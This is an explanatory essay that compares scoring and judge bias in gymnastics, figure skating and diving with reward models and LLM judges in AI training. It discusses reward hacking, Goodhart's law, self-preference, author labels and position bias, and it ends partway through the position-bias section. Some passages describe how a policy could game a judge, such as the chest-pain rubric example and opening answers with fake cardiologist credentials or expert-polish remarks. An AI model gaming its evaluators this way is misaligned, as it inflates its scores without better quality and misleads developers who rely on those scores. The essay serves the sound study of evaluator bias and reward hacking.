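# What judged sports reveal about performers optimising against human evaluators

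## What do a sports judge and a reward model have in common?

In judged sports such as artistic gymnastics, figure skating and diving, officials decide the result mainly by giving marks for a performance. A sprinter's result comes from a clock, but a gymnast has no score until several judges have watched her and given marks. Gymnasts and skaters train for years to raise their marks, and their coaches study the published rules to learn how judges award them.

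Developers train many AI systems in a way that resembles judged sports. A language model writes an answer, a person or a second model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that its later answers score higher. In both cases the score stands in for quality, which nobody measures directly, and athletes and models are trained to raise it. Sports federations have long dealt with the consequences, including biased marks, exploited rules, and new exploits after reforms. How much of their experience applies to AI training is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how both kinds of score are produced.

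### A gymnastics mark

The International Gymnastics Federation's Code of Points gives each element a value and each fault a deduction. One group of judges works out the difficulty score, which credits what the gymnast attempted. Another group gives the execution score, which reflects how well she did it. The final mark is the sum of the two, minus any penalties for faults such as stepping outside the floor area.

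Under the women's code for 2025 to 2028, a gymnast's difficulty score on the uneven bars counts her eight hardest elements. An A element is worth 0.1, a B 0.2, a C 0.3, and so on. She also earns 0.5 for each of four composition requirements, such as flying from the high bar to the low one, and small bonuses for linking hard elements without a pause. A gymnast who performs two E elements, four Ds and two Cs earns 1.0 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 for them. If she also meets all four requirements (2.0) and earns two bonuses of 0.1, her difficulty score is 5.4.

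The execution score, by contrast, starts at 10 and goes down. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), a statistical analysis of gymnastics marks, explains that every execution judge watches the same routine and applies the deductions in the Code of Points. The deduction is 0.1 for a small fault, 0.3 for a medium one, 0.5 for a large one and 1.0 for a fall. A judge who sees nine small faults and two medium ones subtracts 1.5 and enters 8.5. The other judges will enter something close to that. Officials then discard the extreme marks and average the rest to get the execution score. If that average is 8.5, the gymnast's final mark is 13.9.

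If a gymnast swaps one of her C elements for an E, her difficulty score rises by 0.2. Her total score still rises if the harder element brings one extra small fault, but drops if it brings one extra medium fault. A fall cancels the gain from five such swaps. A coach can calculate this for every element months before any judge sees the routine.

### A skating mark

Under the *Figure Skating Rules* of the International Skating Union, which governs the sport, a technical panel identifies what the skater did, and up to nine judges then grade how well she did it. The panel's three officials come from different countries, can use slow-motion replay, and settle disagreements by majority vote.

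Each element has a base value, which the ISU publishes every year in its Scale of Values. The judges adjust it with a grade of execution, a whole number from −5 to +5. For a jump, each step is worth a tenth of the base value. The ISU drops the highest and lowest grades, averages the rest (a trimmed mean), and adds the result to the base value.

At the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, the Japanese skater Kaori Sakamoto landed a triple Lutz followed by a double toe loop. The Lutz had a base value of 5.90 and the toe loop 1.30, for a total of 7.20. In a combination the grade applies only to the harder jump, so each step was worth 0.59. The judges' grades added 1.60, bringing the score to 8.80, so the trimmed mean of their grades must have been about 2.7. Five grades of +3 and two of +2 would produce that mean.

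Those values belong to the 2025–26 season. Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating* describes small adjustments to the values of triple and quadruple jumps for the following season and some new choreographic elements, within the same system. The grading has also become stricter. According to Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season*, falls and landing errors now cap the grade a jump can receive.

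The technical panel can change a score before any judge does. U.S. Figure Skating's *2025-26 Levels of Difficulty Singles* lists three signs for a jump that lacks rotation. A "q" marks a slight shortfall and leaves the base value unchanged. A "<" cuts the base value to 80%, a rule that the ISU's *Communication No. 2788* (2026) keeps for 2026–27. A "<<" means the jump is scored as one with a full rotation fewer. Two of the technical panel's three officials are enough to call a "<". On Sakamoto's Lutz, that would have removed 1.18 points, as much as if every judge had lowered the grade by two steps.

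The judges also mark the programme as a whole, giving each of three components (composition, presentation and skating skills) between 0.25 and 10 points in quarter-point steps. A fixed factor then scales the components up so that they weigh roughly as much as the elements. The Finnish skating federation's rulebook, Taitoluisteluliitto's *Yksinluistelun kilpailuvaatimukset kaudella 2026–2027* (2026), gives the factors for the free skate, the longer of the two programmes, as 2.67 for senior women and 3.33 for senior men. A woman whose components average 9.00, 9.00 and 9.25 therefore gets 27.25 × 2.67 = 72.76 points. If the panel likes her a little better and adds a quarter-point to each component, she gains 2.00 points, twice the deduction for a first fall. Judges base that quarter-point on criteria such as "musical sensitivity and timing", which they have to interpret without a table of faults.

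A skater's score for one programme is elements plus components, minus deductions, and a competition adds up two programmes. In *Judging by the Rules?*, Lom (2024) illustrates this with Nathan Chen's winning score at the 2022 Olympics, which was 218.63 for the free skate and 332.6 in total, 22.55 ahead of the silver medallist. She compares this with an organ competition in which the judges simply argue over technique versus artistry until they agree on a winner. Skating's old 6.0 system fell somewhere between the two, since judges gave marks but used them to rank skaters against one another. In 2004, after a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the ISU replaced it with the itemised points described above. Lom, following the historian Theodore Porter, doubts that itemising can remove all judgement, because every rule has ambiguities that its writers missed.

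### How a score trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program does something and receives a number called a reward, and training then makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. The program being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model viewed as a rule for producing responses to prompts. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, the reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Nobody can write such a check for a letter of condolence, so for tasks like that developers turned to human opinion.

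Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one, many thousands of times over. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

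P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of one point means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, it scores the responses the policy writes, and no person needs to read them. The training procedure then shifts the policy towards responses that scored well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

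RLHF resembles the 6.0 system more than it resembles modern skating. The raw material is a set of comparisons, and nobody has written down what a response must contain to earn its points. Rubric-based RL is closer to the Code of Points. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method: an LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's responses, marks each response against a written list of criteria, and the mark becomes the reward. Developers use it for creative writing, health advice and other open-ended work. Suppose a user asks about chest pain. A rubric might give five points for telling the user to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms and two for plain language. A response that does the first and the last earns seven points out of ten, a reward of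 0.7. (Where the language model checks one criterion at a time, developers often call it a verifier.)

Training raises a score produced by a reward model or an LLM judge. This score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what developers want, which is a good response. The proxy reward and the quality of responses usually rise together, at least for a while. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while quality stays flat or falls. The policy in the chest-pain example might start ending every response with the assurance that it has covered all urgent symptoms. If the LLM judge gives credit for the assurance, training will reinforce it, whether or not the advice has improved. To catch reward hacking, developers can score a sample of responses with a reference judge, a stronger or independent evaluator that was not used in training.

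### Goodhart's law and the parts of a score

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know a looser version: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

That version covers several different things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, all easy to picture in gymnastics.

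Marks can overstate the quality of top scorers even without misconduct. If marks contain random error, the gymnast with the top mark is probably good and probably also lucky. Suppose true quality in a field of gymnasts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the error in a mark has a standard deviation of 0.15. Quality then accounts for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0225), or 80%, of the variance in the marks. If a gymnast scores 0.5 above the average, the best estimate of that gymnast's true quality is only 0.4 above average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it affects every inexact measure.

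The extremal form appears when performers push a measure outside the range in which people first found it reliable. A committee that sets element values by watching ordinary routines has learned little about routines designed around those values. In the causal form, the person relying on the measure makes it unreliable by intervening. A national coach notices that her best gymnasts look confident when they salute the judges, so she drills the whole squad in confident saluting and can no longer use the salute to tell who is good. The adversarial form involves someone else with different aims. The federation wants fine gymnastics, but a gymnast who wants a medal is free to read the code with only the medal in mind. It is debatable whether a policy fits the adversarial form, since it can exploit a reward model in the same way without having aims of its own, because training keeps whatever scored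 well.

To say where a score goes wrong, it helps to split it up:

score = quality + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues write an LLM judge's score in this form. Mercier and Heiniger model a gymnastics mark similarly, as true quality plus a random judging error.

Quality is how good the performance really was. For a skating judge, that means how well the skater jumped, spun and interpreted the music, and for an LLM judge, how well the response serves the person who asked. Nobody observes quality in either case, so Mercier and Heiniger had to use a substitute, the median of the marks that a routine received. Measured against a median, judges are by definition too harsh about as often as they are too generous, and a preference that the whole panel shares does not show up. Likewise, a reference judge in AI training does not reveal a preference it shares with the judge that supplied the rewards.

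Bias is error in a consistent direction. The standard example in sport is national bias, where judges score performers from their own country higher than the rest of the panel does. Wang and colleagues list counterparts in LLM judges, which tend to give higher scores to long answers, flattery and assurances that the answer is correct. The term also has to cover the error that arises when a judge applies the code perfectly but the code itself values the wrong thing. Retraining the judge helps only when the judge has misapplied the code.

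Bias does harm only when it differs between performances. A judge who gives every skater an extra half-point changes no placings. The same holds for a reward model that scores every response one point too high, since the formula above uses only the gap between two scores. Performers can exploit bias when it raises scores more for some kinds of performance than others and they can choose to give those kinds. Reward hacking occurs when a policy's average bias term rises during training but its average quality does not.

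Noise is error with no consistent direction. A judge may blink during a landing, or sit at an angle that hides a bent knee. An LLM judge may score the same response differently on two readings, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Averaging over several judges reduces the noise but not any bias they share. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time. Its odd errors may look random to a person scanning a list of scores, but they are repeatable, so a policy that finds one can exploit it repeatedly, while a gymnast can't make a judge blink at the same moment again.

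### The correspondence

| Judged sport | AI training | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Policy | Performs, and changes in response to scores |
| Judge | Reward model or LLM judge | Turns a performance into a number |
| Scoring code | Rubric | Lists in advance what earns and loses points |
| Season | Training run | Repeats the cycle of performance, score and adjustment |

Performers and judges in sport may behave differently from their counterparts in AI training, even though their roles match. The comparison has serious limits. For example, athletes get tired and perform before judges only a few dozen times a year. The table is therefore a source of hypotheses to test directly on AI systems. National bias and a preference for long answers are both biases in the sense of the equation, but a skater cannot change her nationality to suit the panel, while a policy can easily write more.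 If the comparison holds, training should amplify the effect of the length bias but not of a bias that the policy cannot exploit by changing its behaviour. A developer can test this by planting each kind of bias in an LLM judge and observing how the policy's behaviour changes during training.

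## Do judges give higher marks to performers they already rate highly?

A skater can build a reputation over several seasons, and judges may end up marking it along with the programme. *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Tran, 2004) quotes the television analyst Elfi Schlegel on a high score for an error-filled routine at the Athens Olympics: "I know she has the reputation but that's not right." In skating, the ISU's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2018) require officials to mark only the performance and "not be influenced by reputation or past performance".

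Competition results alone can't show whether a good reputation raises an athlete's marks, because athletes with good reputations are usually better. To test this, a researcher has to keep the performance the same and change what the judge expects of it.

### The same performance with different expectations

*The name game*, the University of Ottawa thesis behind Findlay and Ste-Marie's 2004 article, reports an experiment of this kind. Judges watched the short programmes of fourteen female skaters. Some judges knew the skater they were watching and others did not. Under the 6.0 system, then in use, each judge gave one mark for technical merit and one for artistic impression. They also gave a technical base mark, named the elements they had seen and listed the deductions.

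Skaters placed higher with judges who knew them (t = 2.43, p < .05). If the test compared each skater's average placement under the two conditions, that t-value over fourteen skaters corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.65, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. Judges who knew a skater gave higher marks for technical merit and artistic impression, and a higher base mark. Their deductions and their accuracy in naming the elements did not differ significantly from those of the other judges. They apparently saw the same jumps and mistakes but marked the performance more generously.

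With only fourteen skaters, the experiment could easily have missed a small shift in the deductions. It also varied whether judges knew a skater, which is not quite the same as whether they thought highly of her. Part of the advantage could come from familiarity, or from loyalty to someone from the same skating community.

Gymnastics coaches traditionally send out their weakest gymnast first and their best last, so judges expect a good routine from whoever performs fifth for a team. In *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, Plessner (1999) had 48 gymnastics judges score a videotaped men's team competition in which certain routines appeared either first or fifth in the team's order. Whether placement affected the scores depended on how difficult the judging task was. Plessner traced the effect partly to shortcuts in arriving at a score and partly to how judges recorded single elements.

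Expectations therefore seem to have affected perception in one experiment more than the other, changing what Plessner's judges noted down but having little effect on the skating judges' notes. The difference may be due to the tasks. A gymnastics judge has to spot a bent knee or a small step at full speed, and an expectation can influence the decision when the judge is unsure. Most of the deductions in a skating short programme at the time were for failed or missing required elements, which are harder to overlook.

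Plessner's result also has an explanation that doesn't involve reputation. Fasold and colleagues (2015) point out that judges who have seen few performances need to calibrate their scale. They avoid very high marks early because something better may follow, so a good routine gets a lower mark if it comes first. This explanation is simpler than assuming that judges reason about coaches' line-ups. But it accounts more easily for cautious total scores than for differences in how judges recorded individual elements, so expectation probably contributed to the result too.

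### Evidence from real competitions

Judges in a laboratory know that their marks won't decide a medal. In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty looks for the same bias in real skating competitions, where judges should ignore the earlier short programme when they mark the free skate.

Courty uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. The starting order in the free skate provides the cut-offs. Under the 2018 rules for men and women at major events, the top three in the short programme skate last, in an order decided by lot. The skaters in fourth to sixth place go just before them, those in seventh to ninth before that, and those in tenth to twelfth earlier still. A skater who finishes third by 0.1 points is hardly better than the one who finishes fourth, but skates in a different group. If free-skate marks jump between third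 and fourth place, the judges' knowledge of the earlier result is a better explanation than a difference in ability.

Suppose the top six score 80, 76, 72.1, 72.0, 68 and 64 in the short programme. The first three average 76.0 and the next three 68.0. A judge who thinks of skaters as "top three" and "the rest of the last group" will expect a gap of eight points between the groups, even though the third and fourth skaters are only 0.1 apart. Courty calls group membership a coarse signal. A fine signal identifies each skater's exact place. Starting order gives a fine signal when skaters start in reverse order of their results, which the ISU lets organisers do at smaller international competitions.

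Courty finds that judges rely on earlier scores even though they are explicitly told not to, particularly when the signal is coarse, and that this distorts the final rankings. His abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the bias could be a tenth of a point or several points. The method also has a weakness, because skaters of equal ability at the border may not perform equally well. A skater who moves from fourth to third starts later, after a longer wait and perhaps before a more excited crowd.

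*Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests* (Mitsuhashi and Min, 2017) studied skaters who stood between second and ninth after the short programme at 60 major competitions between 2006 and 2013. Mitsuhashi and Min predicted that judges would give lower component marks in the free skate to skaters who were far behind the next rival above or only just ahead of the next one below, because judges expect such skaters to lose heart or crack under pressure. The results matched this prediction. They also estimated each skater's component marks from their technical score and analysed how far the actual marks differed. This only partly accounts for skaters who really did perform worse, because a nervous skater can land every jump but skate without much expression, and so deserve lower component marks.

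Skating's procedures also make it hard for judges to ignore past performance, as the rules require. The ISU requires a scoreboard at its championships that shows each skater's place in the previous programme. Even in the short programme, the draw uses the World Standings to put the higher-ranked half later in the starting order. The technical panel has to attend practice sessions, so its members have often seen a skater land or miss a jump before she attempts it in competition.

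*Quality, Subjectivity, and Sustained Superior Performance at the Olympic Games* (Waguespack and Salomon, 2016) compares countries' results across Olympic sports. The data cover 208 countries and 42 sports from 1896 to 2008, according to NYU Stern's *In the Olympics, Success Breeds Success*, a summary from Salomon's university. Past success predicted later success across sports, but more strongly in those where judges or referees influence the result. Track and field is at the objective end of the paper's scale and figure skating is at the subjective end.

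Sports differ in many other ways. Figure skating, for instance, needs expensive rinks and experienced coaches, and countries that have them tend to keep them. Waguespack and Salomon therefore looked within a single sport, boxing, where a bout can end by knockout or by the judges' decision. A country's past success predicted wins by decision better than wins by knockout. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a knockout can come from a single lucky punch, and past success predicts lucky events badly even if the judges are unbiased.

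### Is a reputation fair evidence?

A judge might defend herself by saying that reputation is information. She has seen a difficult routine once, at speed and from one side, and she has good reason to think that a world champion did it well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior knowledge with new evidence, supports her up to a point:

estimate = w × what she saw + (1 − w) × what she expected

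w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the typical error of her expectation and e is the typical error of her observation. With s = 0.3 and e = 0.15, the same spreads as in the earlier gymnastics example, w is 0.8. Suppose two gymnasts perform routines that both look like 8.6 to her, but from past seasons she expected 8.9 from one and 8.5 from the other. Her best estimates are 8.66 and 8.58, a difference of 0.08. If the routines are harder to judge and e rises to 0.3, the difference grows to 0.20.

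A Bayesian judge would therefore rely on reputation most where performances are hardest to assess. That fits Waguespack and Salomon's pattern across sports, and it could explain why the difficulty of the task mattered in Plessner's experiment. Neither his experiment nor *The name game* rules out such a judge. Both show that marks can change when the performance doesn't, but a Bayesian judge's marks would change too. The experimenter chose each performer's place in the line-up in Plessner's videos, so it carried no information, but the judges had learnt in real meets that it usually does.

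Courty's result is harder to reconcile with good Bayesian reasoning. Short-programme scores are public, and a judge who used them properly would expect nearly the same performance from the skaters in third and fourth place. If marks jump between those two places, judges are using cruder information than they have. Waguespack and Salomon suggest that judges may also avoid giving a champion a low mark because they worry about having to justify it, a motive that has little to do with accuracy.

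A panel can overrate a favourite even when each judge is a careful Bayesian who makes the best individual estimate she can. Suppose nine judges make independent observation errors of 0.15 each. Their average has an error of only 0.05, so the panel should give reputation a weight of about 3%. But if the judges share the same expectations and each gives reputation a weight of 20%, their average also gives it 20%, about seven times too much.

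A judge who lets a skater's short programme raise her marks for the free skate also counts the short programme twice, because the competition already adds the two scores together. The prize is for what the athlete did that day, and a Bayesian judge will underrate an unknown skater who gives the best performance of her life.

Athletes and coaches can create some of these expectations on purpose. The easiest way is to change the line-up. If judges expect the last gymnast to be the best, a coach can give that advantage to whichever gymnast needs it by putting them last. Skaters' World Standings take longer to influence. The ISU bases them on the most important results of the current season and the two before it, so a federation can improve a skater's ranking by choosing her competitions well, and a better ranking earns her a later start at championships. Accounts of federations promoting their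 athletes to judges more directly are mostly anecdotal.

### Author labels and LLM judges

An LLM judge normally scores each response with no memory of the policy's earlier ones, so a policy can't build a reputation over a career as a skater does. But the judge's training text includes many claims about which authors, institutions and AI models are good, so a name attached to a response can affect its score.

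Naming a text's author, with no other detail, often has little effect on how the text is judged. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models agreed with narrative statements that the prompt attributed to a person, to an LLM or to nobody. Compared with no attribution, naming an LLM as the author lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2. OpenAI's o3-mini instead agreed slightly more when the prompt gave any author, by 0.67% for a person and 0.60% for an LLM. The differences are statistically reliable, but most would not decide a comparison between a good answer and a bad one.

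Labels can matter more when they refer to the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs choose sets of constraints for a story from a shared list, then score one another's choices. They used constraints instead of ordinary prose because a model might recognise its own style in prose. Without labels, no model favoured its own choices, and after controls for quality and strictness there was a small bias against them. Scores rose when the prompt labelled a choice as the judge's own and fell when it labelled the choice as another's, regardless of who had made it.

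Human reviewers also respond to names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) cites a study of scientific peer review, *Nobel and novice: Author prominence affects peer review*, and another study reporting that humans and LLM judges both rely on labels when they assess trust. A reward model's training data could therefore contain a preference for prestigious authors if the raters saw who wrote each text. In ordinary preference collection, raters compare anonymous responses, so they can infer authorship only from clues in the text.

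Asking a judge to explain its verdict may not reveal this bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) inserted labels such as "expert", "human" and "LLM" and found that when a judge changed its verdict, its explanation did not name the label as the reason.

### Preference for one's own family

Most research on favouritism among LLM judges concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves, and the related tendency to favour models of the same family, such as two versions of Claude. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right, and Schlegel's complaint was hard to assess for the same reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for real quality by comparing the judge's score for its own response with a "gold" judgement of the same response.

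*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge, much as *The name game* did with skaters. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgements, ranked its own higher than the rest of the panel did. The effect remained after controlling for the order of presentation and the judges' general generosity. Hiding the models' names reduced it by only about 8%.

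This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, whose judges lost their self-preference when they worked blind, but the materials differ. Unlike a list of story constraints, a medical answer has a style and a point of view. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it when writing and reward it when judging, even if it doesn't recognise the author. Self-preference on ordinary text seems to be largely a preference for familiar kinds of answers, which anonymity can't remove.

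Self-bias varies considerably between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for quality, almost none in weaker Claude models and a negative bias in Llama 3 8B. The bias was about as large as a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is small but enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found bias in newer models too. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

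*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found self-preference in every representative model tested, although it was low in GPT-4o. The paper's evidence for family preference is weaker. Nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models were positive, and twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

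### Can a policy write its own reputation?

This bias matters in training if the cue to the author's identity is part of the response, because the policy can then produce it. If the developer's software adds the author's name to the prompt instead, the policy has no control over it, and the developer can leave the name out.

Several of the cues that researchers use to test judges are of this second kind. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) puts "GPT-4:" in front of an answer to suggest a capable author, or "GPT-2:" to suggest an outdated one, and leaves the content alone. Another of its tests inserts a plausible academic citation. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a bias towards text that comes with a remark such as "this has been polished by experts". A policy can write all of these in a few words. Where a skater needs years of results to become known as a champion, a policy can open its answer with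 the credentials of a senior cardiologist, and can do so in every response once training has rewarded it. (Praise for its own answer is a close relative.)

When a judge favours models from its own family, the bias can cancel out during training. The judge usually compares responses from a single policy, so if it adds the same bonus to all of them, their ranking doesn't change, as with the extra half-point for every skater. The bias does distort results when a developer compares the policy with a competitor's model, or checks the gains with a reference judge from the same family as the training judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own output, and treats a shared family as a separate source of bias. By that standard, a reference judge from another developer is the safer choice.

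The bonus does affect training if it varies from one response to the next. *Beyond the Surface* identifies the style of a response as one influence on self-preference, and *Who Judges Matters* records the probability the judge model assigns to each word of a response, to measure how much of the family effect this explains. A policy can change both. If the judge favours familiar phrasing, responses that sound more like the judge score a little higher, and training makes later responses sound even more like it. The policy then comes to resemble the judge's model family, even if it didn't at the start and the developer has removed every name from the prompt.

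## Does the order of performance change the score?

A gymnast's place in the starting order may affect her score even if the judges have never heard of her. In 2012 Jordyn Wieber, the reigning world champion, failed to qualify for the Olympic all-around final. Slate (2012) reported that the coach Bela Karolyi blamed the American team for sending her out first, because he believed later performers get better scores.

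Starting order could affect scores in two ways. Marks may drift over a whole session (an overall order effect), or a mark may depend on the performance just before it (a sequential order effect). *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2015) tests the two effects separately.

A brilliant routine can raise the next gymnast's mark (assimilation) or lower it (contrast). Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) argue in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* that the direction depends on whether the judge focuses on the two performers' similarities or their differences. In one of their laboratory studies, they varied the apparent nationalities of two gymnasts. The second gymnast's mark moved towards the first's when they seemed to come from the same country, and away from it when they didn't.

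### Holding back the top marks

The calibration account, a rival explanation of Plessner's result, applies to low marks as well as high ones. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) explains that a judge who gives an early routine the top or bottom mark has no more extreme mark left for a later one that is even better or worse. She therefore stays near the middle of the scale until she has seen enough of the field. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) considers this caution efficient. In a random order of eight gymnasts, the first has only a one-in-eight chance of being the best.

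Calibration should therefore hurt good performers who go early but help poor ones. Unkelbach and Memmert report this pattern from experiments with filmed oral exams. Good exams never received an A when judged first, but did 11.5% of the time when judged fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4% of the time when judged first and 30.6% when judged fifth.

Other theories also predict cautious early marks. A judge with nothing to compare the first routine with might measure it against the best she remembers from her career, and find it ordinary. An earlier experiment, *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012), helps separate the two explanations. Participants all judged the same single gymnastics routine. Of the 21 people who expected to see only that routine, 12 called it "good" or "bad" instead of "average". Of the 20 who expected eight routines, only 5 did. Nobody had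 watched an earlier routine, so the difference apparently came from what they thought would follow. The experiment is small, though, and a three-point scale is much cruder than a gymnastics mark.

If the account is right, average marks can hide the effect. In a field with as many weak performers as strong ones, judges' early caution raises the weak performers' marks and lowers the strong performers' marks, so the average may not change. Upward drift should be easier to find in a final, where all the performers are strong.

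### Conflicting results from competitions

Skating scores seem to drift upward through the running order. Bruine de Bruin's *Save the last dance for me* (2005) found that later performers did better in both the Eurovision Song Contest and the World and European figure skating championships. Slate cites her figures for skating between 1994 and 2004, which give the last skater a 14% chance of winning and the first skater 3%. Those figures alone are weak evidence of an order effect, because the leaders skate last in the free skate. But the first-round order was random in those years, and skaters who drew a late place got better marks in both that round and the next. The draw may have helped them twice, since a better first-round result also earned a later start in the second.

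Going first, rather than late, can be an advantage. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, favour the first dish they taste in a blind test.

Studies of gymnastics conflict, partly because they differ in how gymnasts were given their places in the starting order. Damisch and colleagues analysed scores from the 2004 Olympics and found that gymnasts scored higher after a high-scoring predecessor. Slate puts the effect at up to 0.2 points, as much as a gymnast gains by replacing a C element with an E. But the starting order was not random, which could produce the same result even with perfectly fair judges. Suppose eight gymnasts perform from weakest to strongest, and an accurate panel gives them the marks they deserve, 8.0, 8.1 and so on up to 8.7. The marks rise throughout,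 which looks like an overall order effect, and each high mark follows another fairly high one, which looks like assimilation.

Rotthoff tried to avoid this problem by using the 2009 World Championships, which had no team competition and so, in his view, no line-ups for coaches to arrange. He found that scores rose during the competition but did not depend on the previous gymnast. When he repeated the analysis on 1,239 routines from the 2013 championships, the rise disappeared once he accounted for each routine's difficulty. Gymnasts with harder routines may have tended to go later, which would happen only by chance if the order were random. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, object that Rotthoff used qualifying rounds, where coaches could still choose who went when.

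Joustra and colleagues studied only single-apparatus finals, such as the beam final, because organisers draw lots for the order. They checked that the order had no relation to how the gymnasts ranked in qualification, then analysed execution scores from 862 men's and 572 women's routines between 2009 and 2017. They found no link between a gymnast's score and the score of the gymnast before. Starting position made no difference for men either, but women's scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 points with each later place. In a final of eight, the last woman would gain 0.07 to 0.21 points over the first, which could decide a medal. At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor, who went second, and Aly Raisman, who went last, tied for third on beam, and Raisman took the bronze because her execution score was higher.

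Order may not affect women and men differently. The estimated effect per place is 0.044 standard deviations for women and 0.006 for men, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.015. The gap between these estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If the difference is real, Joustra and colleagues suggest that it arises because the women's code leaves judges more freedom, with artistry deductions of up to one point on beam and two on floor. Women may also perform better when they know what score they need. However, Helder, in a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compared women's performances in finals with their own performances in qualification and found no order effect of either kind.

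The men's result has held up better. *Start order and medal outcomes* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) examined 580 appearances in men's finals at twelve Olympics and World Championships from 2013 to 2024, five of which Joustra and colleagues had also covered. Starting position did not predict rankings or medals on any of the six apparatuses. When Chen and colleagues split each final into an earlier and a later half, the later gymnasts won more medals on the pommel horse, 23 against 13, and averaged 8.41 for execution against 8.07. On the rings the earlier gymnasts won more, 22 against 14, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even if start order had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one of six apparatuses crossing the usual 5% threshold, so the pommel horse result may well be luck.

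Diving offers apparent evidence of contrast. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Olympic finals, in which eight pairs dive in each of five or six rounds. Across a whole event, high scores tended to follow high scores, as in assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives and make more mistakes in the later rounds, so the high scores cluster early. Within single rounds, the correlation between a score and the one before it was negative in six of the eight events (−0.19 to −0.36) and about zero in the other two. Kramer concludes that divers lose marks by following a strong pair.

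Fair judges would produce a negative correlation here too. If one of eight dives scores above the round's average, the other seven must average slightly below it, so the next dive will probably score lower. In a random order this alone gives a correlation of about −0.14, and the average over Kramer's eight events is −0.21. The organisers also draw the order once and keep it for every round. If a weak pair draws the place after a strong one, the whole panel will record the same drop each round. The thousands of scores therefore come from only eight draws, which makes the case for contrast much weaker than it looks.

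### Position bias in LLM judges

The order of responses doesn't affect an LLM judge that scores each one in a separate session. But it matters when the judge reads two responses together and picks the better one, a common way of comparing models. The judge may favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Researchers call this position bias and test for it by swapping the two responses and asking the judge again.

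*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports such a test on 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave incompatible verdicts 25.3% of the time, Qwen3 4B 44.4% and Llama 3 8B 76.2%. Some of this inconsistency may be random variation rather than position bias.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports which position language-model judges favoured when they compared pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. GPT-4o mini also favoured the summary that came second, in 273 of its 329 order-dependent pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a weaker preference, favouring the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

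According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. This is what one would expect if a position simply adds a bonus b to one side of the formula for preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b))

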